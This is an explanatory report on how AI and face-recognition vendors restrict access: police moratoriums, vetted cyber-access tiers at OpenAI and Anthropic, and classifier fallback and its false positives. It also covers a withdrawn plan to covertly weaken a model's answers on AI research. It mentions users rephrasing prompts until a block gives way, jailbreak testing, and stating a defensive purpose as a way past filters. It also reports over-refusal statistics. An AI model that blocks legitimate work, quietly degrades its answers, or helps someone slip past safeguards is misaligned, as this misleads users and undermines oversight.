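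In May 2024 Microsoft extended its restriction to Azure OpenAI Service, which gives developers access to OpenAI's models, including some that can interpret images, through Microsoft's cloud. The first version of the service's new code of conduct appeared to ban all use by US police departments, but Microsoft then said this wording was a mistake and the ban covered only face recognition. Police could therefore still use the models for other work, such as drafting reports. The code also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings.

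Microsoft has thus applied its 2020 position to a technology Smith could not have had in mind. The rule is hard to enforce for the same reasons that apply to Rekognition, and also because a general-purpose model has no separate face function for Microsoft to monitor, a problem that also arises with emotion inference.

### Whether police lost access to the technology

No national count of police face searches appears to cover the years before and after June 2020, so nobody can say precisely how much the pledges reduced police use. They could not have reduced it much directly, because Microsoft had no police departments to cut off and Amazon had few known police customers. Many departments already bought from specialist vendors, whose main business is supplying governments.

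Detroit's police, for example, had spent an estimated $1.8 million on a face recognition system since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. The system came from DataWorks Plus, a specialist vendor that had made no such pledge. Police had used it in the case of Robert Williams, a Black man they wrongly arrested. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than the software.

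Clearview AI, the best known of the specialists, sells police a search engine for faces, using billions of pictures copied from websites and social media. It was already selling to police before the pause. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches on the search engine. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests demand remained strong.

Not all of Clearview's business can be credited to Amazon's withdrawal, because the two products differ. Rekognition compares a face with pictures that the customer supplies, so a sheriff's office can find only people whose photographs it already has. Clearview supplies the pictures itself and can identify someone police have never arrested. A department might have bought Clearview even if Rekognition had still been available. For matching against mug shots, the closer substitutes for Rekognition come from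 companies such as DataWorks Plus and NEC, a Japanese firm. Mobile Fortify, an app that US immigration officers use to identify people, uses NEC's technology, according to Biometric Update.

Face recognition has also continued to spread to new police forces. In August 2026 eight civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to police in Nottinghamshire, England, about a proposed roll-out of live face recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*). In the United States, the ACLU filed two lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over wrongful arrests involving incorrect matches (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

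Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* reported Smith's 2020 warning that the three companies' moves would be less effective if others did not follow. That is roughly what happened. A sheriff's office that had built its own search tool on Rekognition had to replace it or do without, while departments with a specialist vendor were unaffected. The pledges may still have had some indirect effect, because campaigners for local bans could point to three well-known companies that had publicly treated police use as a problem.

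### The argument over a revocable pause

The companies presented their restrictions as a way to give lawmakers time. Rules are harder to pass once police departments depend on a technology. A vendor can avoid adding to that dependence by withholding its own product, but only a law can bind every vendor. Amazon wanted rules that would let police use face recognition to generate leads, with a human making the final decision. It argued that nobody should ban a new technology because of its potential misuse, and it opposed moratoriums that some cities had passed and members of Congress had proposed.

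Civil rights groups welcomed the pause but did not want to depend on it. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future pointed out that Amazon "could change its mind tomorrow" (McGrath, *Why Amazon’s indefinite ban on facial recognition isn’t a real win for privacy rights*). MediaJustice, another campaign group, wanted a permanent commitment that also covered federal agencies. The ACLU wanted to end police use, whichever company supplied the technology. The EFF objects to more than bias. It holds that the technology is too dangerous for police even when it is fully accurate, so better software would not be a reason to lift a ban (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

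Bill Johnson, executive director of the National Association of Police Organizations, accused Amazon of pandering to public opinion and noted that it still made money from storing officers' body-camera footage. He agreed with Amazon that a match should be only a lead and that people must decide whether it is correct.

In 2020, Evan Greer, deputy director of Fight for the Future, predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its software and then lobby for rules that let it profit. The pause still stands more than six years later, so the critics were wrong to expect a quick return to police sales. Their view that the promise was weak has held up, because Amazon narrowed it within weeks and the public cannot see how the company enforces it or stop the company from ending it.

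Congress passed none of the bills introduced in 2020, and no federal law was close to passing when Amazon removed its deadline the following May. This avoided an embarrassing return to police sales, but it also removed the date by which Amazon had asked Congress to act. Microsoft's condition, a law "grounded in human rights", has no date either, and Microsoft would decide for itself whether a new law met it.

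State and local governments did more. Portland, Oregon, was among the cities that banned the technology. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then allowed it again under conditions the next year. A law can therefore be as temporary as a company's pause, though the legislature had to vote publicly to reverse this one. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searching for missing people and trafficking victims. These exceptions resemble Amazon's, but the Act requires a judge or an independent authority to approve most permitted uses.

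On 25 September 2026, five members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. They could use such systems only with explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. States would have to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants. Unlike Amazon's pause, the bill would cover the FBI, whichever company made the software.

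## Keeping a capability for vetted users only

A provider that gates a capability closes it to everyone and then admits the users it has vetted. Amazon's pause does the opposite, leaving face search open to everyone except the police. Applicants for a gated capability must show who they are and why they need it, whereas Amazon has to find out for itself which customers are police.

Since June 2022, Microsoft has required approval for face verification and identification under a policy called Limited Access. It applied the same rule to celebrity recognition in two other products, to software that recognises people by voice, and to the professional version of a tool for creating synthetic voices. The other functions of these services needed no registration.

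Microsoft gave existing customers a year to get approval. A bank whose app already checked selfies could apply in the autumn while the app kept running, but a bank launching such an app had to get approval first. An existing customer that applied early and was turned down still had months to find another supplier.

Limited Access relies heavily on what customers say they plan to do. The vetted-access programs that OpenAI and Anthropic opened for cybersecurity in 2026 add conditions on how approved customers secure their accounts, which of their staff may use the models, and what records the provider keeps.

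### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

Requests for security work are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing the code or someone planning to attack a system that runs it. Classifiers, the automated systems that decide whether to block a request, therefore stop some legitimate work. In February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which considered the user's identity as well as the request.

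By May the company offered three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how they handled a request for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered a harmless scanner instead. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to attack a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of users, wrote the exploit and demonstrated it on a test service. A request to attack a server doesn't prove that its owner has agreed, so OpenAI has to rely on what it already knows about the user.

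In August OpenAI gave Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, two access tiers, Blue and Red. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often, and offered it to Red users.

OpenAI measured how often each model responded to requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers OpenAI had already approved complained that it kept refusing their requests. The test does not cover the routine defensive work Blue is meant for,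 such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works.

OpenAI has since released newer models and put most of them behind the higher tier. OpenAI currently assigns them as follows.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
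| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

In August OpenAI described its Blue tier as a way to use its frontier general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defenders. Blue approval alone now makes no difference on GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2. Individuals cannot apply for the Red tier, so an independent researcher has to choose between a newer model and an older one that refuses less. If OpenAI retires the older models without changing the tiers, Blue approval alone will make no difference on any model.

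Access also changes for Red users. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. It introduced its newest specialist model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026, but only Red organisations that get further approval can use it.

An organisation applies to Daybreak through an administrator, who may have to describe its security team, the planned work and the account it will use. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until the administrator turns them on for chosen staff or for a particular API project. Users of OpenAI's coding app must also turn on a setting before making a request. These steps keep the more permissive settings away from employees who don't need them.

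OpenAI also sets security conditions. Since 1 September 2026, individual users have needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI monitors how customers use the models, and its rules forbid testing a system without permission or beyond what the permission covers. A customer who buys a contract may still be denied access.

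### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two programmes from April 2026. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The first users included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, put the initial number at about 50. The other programme, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single level of access and loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

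On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models "block most cyber work" to limit what attackers can do, but that defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
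|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
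| Security conditions | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; controls on outgoing network traffic; background checks | Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated attack challenges. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users outside the program. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*,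 2026). Defense Access could still be useful for defence, because the benchmark consists of multistage attacks. The 46 blocks suggest that a user who passes the two-day review still can't use the model for most offensive work.

Applicants for the Red Team tier must also prove their experience. A security-testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public register of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without a credential must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have public information about its services, have two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide recent evidence of client work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance.

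In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the limit of 75 or 25 users, even one who never uses the model. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses the reduced safeguards in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

Many of the security conditions guard against theft. Anyone who steals an approved firm's API key could send requests as that firm, so Anthropic limits how long a key can last. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and bar its developers from using static or long-lived API keys. A firm whose software still uses such a key will have to change how it authenticates or lose access.

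Anthropic keeps data from participants in the program so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its Mythos or Fable models are also exempt when they use the program internally. For other eligible customers, Anthropic is introducing *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

The data rules also affect customers who buy through a reseller. On Amazon Bedrock, only organisations with an exemption can currently join Anthropic's program, because Bedrock does not yet let people review the requests that Anthropic's automated systems flag. By contrast, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock the day after they launched.

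Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Approval for a tier doesn't permit everything in that tier's field. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden even under Specialized Access.

### A product that customers can prompt

Suppose a six-person firm sells a security assistant to 40 small hospitals. A hospital technician might ask it for a test that would show whether an attacker could get into the booking system. The firm's server sends the question to a model and returns the answer. The model refuses too many of these questions, so the firm applies to OpenAI and Anthropic for vetted access.

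If OpenAI approved the firm for Daybreak Blue, the firm's engineers could use the older models to examine the firm's own code with fewer refusals. The hospitals would notice no difference, because OpenAI forbids customers to extend Daybreak to outside users or product traffic. The firm would have to keep the hospitals' questions in a separate project with standard safeguards.

OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing products to its Daybreak Partner Program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products. The firm in the example is far smaller than either and would need a separate decision from OpenAI.

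Anthropic's ordinary approval also covers only internal use. Once approved, the firm could apply for permission to serve customers, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model. If the firm sent the hospitals' questions through its approved workspace anyway, Anthropic could remove it from the program.

The firm could instead offer a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude and send each hospital finished work they have reviewed. If each hospital asked 25 questions a day, the six employees would have to review 1,000 answers daily. Or the firm could replace the chat window with a button that scans a hospital's software and suggests repairs, though the technicians could no longer ask their own questions. Anthropic accepts applications for this kind of "constrained product" under Defense Access, with data retention on, and aims to decide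 in about a week.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) treats direct access as the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. Someone who can receive only a patch has far less opportunity to do that. By vetting the firm in the example, Anthropic learns little about the technicians at 40 hospitals, or about a criminal who buys a subscription under a false name. Amazon faces a similar problem when a contractor uses Rekognition on behalf of police. Anthropic limits what the product lets end users do so that it doesn't have to identify all of them, but the firm has to redesign its product as a result.

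Anthropic also lets customers of some third-party platforms apply for approval themselves. If the firm had such an arrangement with Anthropic, each hospital could link its account and go through its own review. The hospitals could then keep the chat window, but the firm's 40 customers would each have to apply before they got the full product.

### Delays, refusals and complaints

Some developers who use Claude through another company's software had trouble applying for vetted access. In June 2026 a developer of security apps wrote on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, in a thread called *Cyber blocks*, that Claude Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. The developer had applied to Anthropic, which replied that Cursor users had to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application form. A Cursor employee answered that the company was working on it and would offer it to Enterprise customers first.

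By August, Cursor let customers apply for verification, but only on its Enterprise plan. In another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a Cursor employee told a user who did defensive work that customers on individual plans could not apply. Anthropic itself accepts individuals, so this user was excluded because they went through Cursor.

Cursor's Enterprise customers have to give up some privacy to use the less restricted models. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* warns that Cursor cannot honour its Privacy Mode or a customer's zero-data-retention policy for requests to these models. Cursor helps with the application but takes no part in the agreement, so a security team that chose Cursor partly for its privacy settings has to accept different terms set by Anthropic, the model provider.

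Professionals who bought directly from Anthropic also complained of refusals. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into new blocks in April, the month Anthropic introduced the original program alongside Opus 4.7. Helton noted that AI agents greatly speed up the work of red teams, the specialists who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates on the leading companies' models.

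Upgrading to a new model can also introduce blocks. In September, the German blogger Sebastian van de Meer was coding with Opus 5.5 when its safeguards stopped an answer and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. According to the on-screen notice, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and these could flag work unrelated to security. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) explained that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the trigger may be something the user never typed. A developer who moves to a new model may therefore lose a function without any announcement from the provider that it was being withdrawn.

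Approval under the old single-level program was also narrow. In an email to one small software firm, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it would no longer block basic security testing by default, but only for a single organisation account. Each additional account needed its own application, and still does. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations.

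Reviews for Red Team Access now take longer than the two-week target, which Anthropic attributes to high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Both companies warn approved users that they may still get refusals, sometimes because an administrator has not switched on the access and sometimes because a safeguard has blocked permitted work by mistake. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects, so it is hard to tell how often they turn away legitimate defenders.

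### The argument over concentrated access

Limiting a dangerous capability to vetted users lets a provider keep it from the public without taking it from everyone who needs it. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing's members, who had access to Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos entirely, they would have had to search with weaker tools.

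The total does not show how much danger restricting access prevented. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, according to The Hacker News. Some of the others may never have been useful to an attacker, and defenders may have fixed some in time, but the count does not show how many fall into each group.

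Critics object that vetting favours large organisations. At both companies, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, so a skilled independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them cannot apply for the access a corporate team could get. A two-person testing company might meet Anthropic's experience requirements but would also need background checks, controlled devices and network restrictions, which a bank probably has already. These conditions serve a purpose, since a stolen higher-tier account would be especially useful to a criminal, but they cost small applicants more relative to their size.

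Both companies have offered financial help to smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. This funding may help a hospital that qualifies for access but can't afford the model, but it doesn't help independent researchers, who have trouble qualifying in the first place.

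LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. Individual applicants must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm may worry more about its clients' secrets, because its prompts can describe weaknesses the clients have not yet fixed. If Anthropic keeps those prompts, thieves have another place to steal them from. Storing the data in the customer's own cloud reduces this risk but still leaves a record.

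Vetting also gives the provider, and sometimes a government, power over who can defend themselves well. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wanted this access to test its own grid would therefore have to go through a review involving American officials.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limiting capabilities to vetted users concentrates control of AI in a few companies and US agencies. It appeared shortly after a US order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models, and it warns that governments can use safety restrictions to put political pressure on companies. Other countries may respond by choosing Chinese models. It also argues that effort spent restricting access would do more good if spent repairing software, since finding a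 vulnerability does not fix it.

Restricting access can complement fixing vulnerabilities, though. A hospital needs time to install a patch, and keeping the best attack tools from criminals may provide that time. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before attackers got comparable models.

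How long vetting can limit access to a capability depends on how soon people can get a comparable model elsewhere. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of the model Anthropic gave to Glasswing in April 2026 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, and anyone could then run it without applying for access.

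## Blocking, rerouting and rationing requests to a released model

Customers outside the vetted programmes often use the same model as those inside, with some of its abilities blocked. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 and differs mainly in having extra classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects that trigger them: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing model), and work that could speed up the development of frontier AI.

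Anthropic can change these classifiers at any time without changing the model or its name in the API, so a developer can lose a function while still using the same model.

### From a blocked request to a weaker model

Suppose a small firm's program uses Fable 5 to review code, and a customer submits the code for a login page. The firm's server sends it to Anthropic with an instruction to look for mistakes. The classifiers check the request and keep checking while Fable writes its answer. If they detect something that could help an attacker, they stop Fable from responding.

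In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. On the API, another model takes over only if the developer has arranged it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer's server receives a normal response with the code 200, which means success. The answer is empty, and a separate field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could show the customer a blank review, as if Fable had found nothing wrong.

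The refusal usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The firm can write its own code to send the request to another model, or turn on a setting that makes Anthropic do this. With that setting, the firm can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the category. The reply includes the name of the model that answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the firm has reached its rate limit for that model, the firm still gets the refusal. It therefore needs spare capacity on a model other than its first choice.

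For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. This saves the firm from paying for the same refusal on every turn, but Opus 4.8 will probably also answer harmless follow-up questions, such as one about the colour of a login button.

One category of refusals, unrelated to weapons or hacking, covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. A developer whose program asks for a "reasoning" field in each answer can trigger this refusal by accident. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

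OpenAI began rerouting requests in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the level its safety rules call "High" for cybersecurity, but applied safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. Classifiers monitored each conversation and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could send all its requests to GPT-5.2 until the restriction lapsed or the user obtained trusted access.

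At first, some users had to discover the switch themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber said Codex had become slower one afternoon and begun to feel different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI promised to add notifications to its Codex products. By late April, according to Vaughan, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request.

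OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that API customers may instead temporarily lose access to the company's most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one user after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. Suspicious activity by one customer of the code-review firm could then stop the service for all the others for up to seven days, unless OpenAI's support staff restored access sooner.

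Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs a further check. If an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may check all of that account's requests, whatever the subject. Users who don't want to wait can retry with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promises that Codex will not make this switch without telling the user.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin, and explains that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers that block these requests are also meant to stop harmful ones, such as a request for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities.

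The margin reduces the number of dangerous requests that get through when a classifier makes a mistake. It also limits what a jailbreak can achieve, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may obtain only routine help that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would get past the margin altogether. According to Anthropic, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before the launch and failed. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

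These restrictions burden people with harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests to a model are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it flags are harmful.

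The next table adds two variations. In one, the provider widens the safety margin, so the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the other, the provider keeps the original classifier and adds a second check, which confirms 99% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the mistaken ones.

| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
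|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Wider margin | 999 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Original classifier and second check | 980 | 999 | 50% |

The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if the same help was available from another company's model. The second check removes most of the mistaken blocks but lets ten more harmful requests through. Anthropic used a two-stage design for Claude Opus 5, a later model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

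Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions instead of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random, a coding session with 20 such requests has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

An average over all sessions also hides which users are most affected. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable would often have got the older model, while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. Anthropic planned to exempt some researchers through a trusted access programme.

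### Reports of false positives

Complaints rose after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports that month on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users described blocks on prompts written in Russian and on prompts about structural biology or cybersecurity teaching materials. Some users' approved exemptions did not work through the API.

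Companies that build on Claude also had to deal with the complaints. In the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a Cursor customer reported that the model had become unusable. The reply said that the error came from Anthropic and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. It suggested switching to another model, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a user suspected that customers were using up paid credits by rephrasing requests until one got through.

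Users of GPT-5.3-Codex and its successors made similar reports. Vaughan found dozens on GitHub, including one from a user who was only reorganising the interface of their own program and had written no prompts about security. Work on logins, cookies or network traffic seems especially likely to trigger the classifier because the code can resemble an attacker's. Vaughan advises developers to state a defensive purpose in the prompt. This may help honest developers, but attackers can also claim a defensive purpose.

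These complaints show what kinds of work the classifiers block by mistake, but not how often this happens. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar requests went through, and people whose requests succeed have no reason to post about it. Complaints may also rise partly because there are more users.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its early settings blocked more than they needed to. In September it announced changes that would cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, and cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In July, by contrast, Fable 5 had returned from its suspension with an extra classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions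 were one reason the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude. A provider that blocks too much may lose harmless customers to competitors, as well as anyone who switches to avoid the safeguards.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's answers about building frontier language models without telling users. The plan covered requests such as designing the software that trains a model across many machines or the chips it runs on. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage that disclosed this in the original 319-page system card. Unlike the limits on hacking and biology, these would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would answer instead.

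Anthropic named three methods of reducing Fable 5's effectiveness. With any of them, the user would still get an answer from the model, but a worse one. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. Or it could apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model by training a small number of extra or selected parameters.

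Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have noticed a large effect. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. AI laboratories probably send more requests than the average customer, so the real share may have been lower.

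Researchers began protesting within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from people who often disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. He also discussed the policy in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that medical researchers who use AI would suffer.

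Anthropic had separate reasons for imposing the limit and for hiding it. It imposed the limit because it worried that Fable would help other companies build equally dangerous systems, perhaps with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain customers who ignored the terms.

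Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it argued that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and block fewer harmless requests.

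This is a real advantage, because someone who sees a refusal can change a few words and try again, and after enough attempts may learn where the boundary is. Without a refusal, they don't know which attempt worked. But honest researchers can't tell whether the limit affected them either. Neyshabur's medical researchers might never have triggered it, since Anthropic intended it only for frontier model development, but they would have had no way to check.

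Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the safeguard so that Fable would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, refuse them and give a reason. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with few false positives. It seems a visible limit could work without blocking much harmless research, although Anthropic needed time to achieve this and has not published the error rate.

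The change did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Making the refusals visible does not resolve that objection. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered it legitimate for Anthropic to withhold its model from competitors, even for partly commercial reasons, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

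### Testing and billing when the model changes

Hidden limits can make a developer's tests misleading. Suppose a developer asks Fable 5 and a competing model to write 100 pieces of software for training a language model. Fable's code works in 60 cases and the competitor's in 70. If Anthropic has secretly weakened some of Fable's answers, the developer can't tell whether Fable is worse at the task or scored lower because of the limits. The developer might also spend days looking for a fault in its prompts.

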